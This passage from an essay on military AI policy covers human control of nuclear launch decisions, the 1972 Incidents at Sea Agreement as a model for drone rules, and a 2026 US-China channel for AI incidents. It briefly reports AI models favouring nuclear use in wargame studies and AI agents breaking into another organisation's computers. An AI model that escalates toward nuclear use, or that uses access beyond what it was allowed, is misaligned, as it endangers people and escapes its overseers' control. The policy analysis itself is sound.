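The usual reply to these studies is that no government plans to let a model make such decisions. AI Frontiers doubts that any leader would give up the launch decision, and adds that armed forces would gain little from handing it over. AI helps them find small, moving targets quickly, but nuclear plans mostly concern large targets that planners chose long ago.

The public record supports this reply. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, as having said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Unlike Horowitz, they include Russia.

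Payne also accepts the point, telling Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists. The remaining disagreement is about how much that advice matters. AI Frontiers expects leaders to reject advice that contradicts their own judgment, which is plausible for a president with firm views. This argument is less reassuring about the staff who draft the options, because a leader cannot choose a way to de-escalate that the staff left out.

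In November 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping apparently extended the principle of human control beyond nuclear weapons. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Nobody has said publicly what counts as a major operation, and a drone firing at a patrol boat without human involvement might not qualify.

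### Rules for encounters at sea and in the air

Rivals can also agree on how their forces should behave when they meet. The best-known model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 after years of collisions and low passes over each other's ships. It required ships to keep their distance and not to hinder each other's manoeuvres. It also barred crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's vessels. Each navy reported incidents to the other through naval attachés, and officers met every year to go over them.

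Sean Lynn-Jones judged the agreement a success in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), because serious incidents became much less common. The navies kept meeting through the bad relations of the early 1980s, when most other talks stalled. But there was no control group to show whether the agreement caused the decline in incidents, and both governments had wanted calmer relations in 1972 anyway. The agreement did not cover submerged submarines, one of which collided with the American carrier *Kitty Hawk* in 1984. It also did not stop deliberate confrontations. In 1988, two Soviet ships intentionally bumped two American ones in the Black Sea.

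Similar rules have worked less well between the United States and China. The two countries accepted a multinational code for unplanned encounters at sea in 2014 and agreed on bilateral rules for ships and aircraft soon afterward. Yet the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between the autumns of 2021 and 2023, more than in the previous decade. The American and Soviet navies both wanted to operate freely on the high seas, but China objects to American patrols near its coast. Some of its pilots may therefore be taking risks on purpose, which rules against accidents can do little to prevent.

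Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement along the lines of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would give governments a forum for sharing information about where and how they deploy military systems that use machine learning, and it could build on existing talks between the United States and China about maritime incidents. He also points to a political declaration, endorsed by sixty countries, on responsible military use of AI, although it sets general norms and does not govern encounters between militaries.

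Some of the old rules would carry over easily. Navies could program uncrewed boats to keep a minimum distance from foreign warships and never to point weapons at them in peacetime. Other rules relied on captains who could signal to each other and recognise a bluff. An agreement for drones would need a substitute, perhaps a standard radio message that states whose drone it is and whether a person is controlling it. Verification would also be harder, because a navy can see a gun pointing at its ship but can't see which instructions a drone is following.

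Drones might make some incidents less dangerous because nobody is aboard. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump approved strikes and then called them off, saying that the expected 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg similarly found that people with military and national security experience responded less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. But governments that expect a mild reaction may send drones on riskier missions and shoot down more of their opponents' drones.

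### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China have also agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that Bessent proposed this to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. Five days later, at the end of a Trump-Xi summit, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

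The announcement gave no starting date. It also did not specify which incidents would justify a call or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that in mid-November Bessent still described the channel as something the governments were setting up. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. There is no public evidence that either side has used the channel.

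Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly had civilian accidents in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into the other country's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said both leaders should quickly be told of an incident affecting nuclear command systems. Reporting such incidents would be the channel's most valuable use, because an intrusion into those systems could look like preparation for a first strike even if an agent had entered them by accident.

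A warning would work only if the side receiving it believed it. A government that had launched a deliberate cyberattack would have reason to call it an accident, so the channel needs ways to support a claim that an attack was accidental. For example, a government could share the agent's logs or shut the agent down while the other side watches. Either step could expose secrets. Triolo thinks that whether the channel lasts depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

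He also says that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Neither Washington nor Beijing could warn the other of an error that its own armed forces had hidden from it. Each government would also have to answer when the other called. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined the call.
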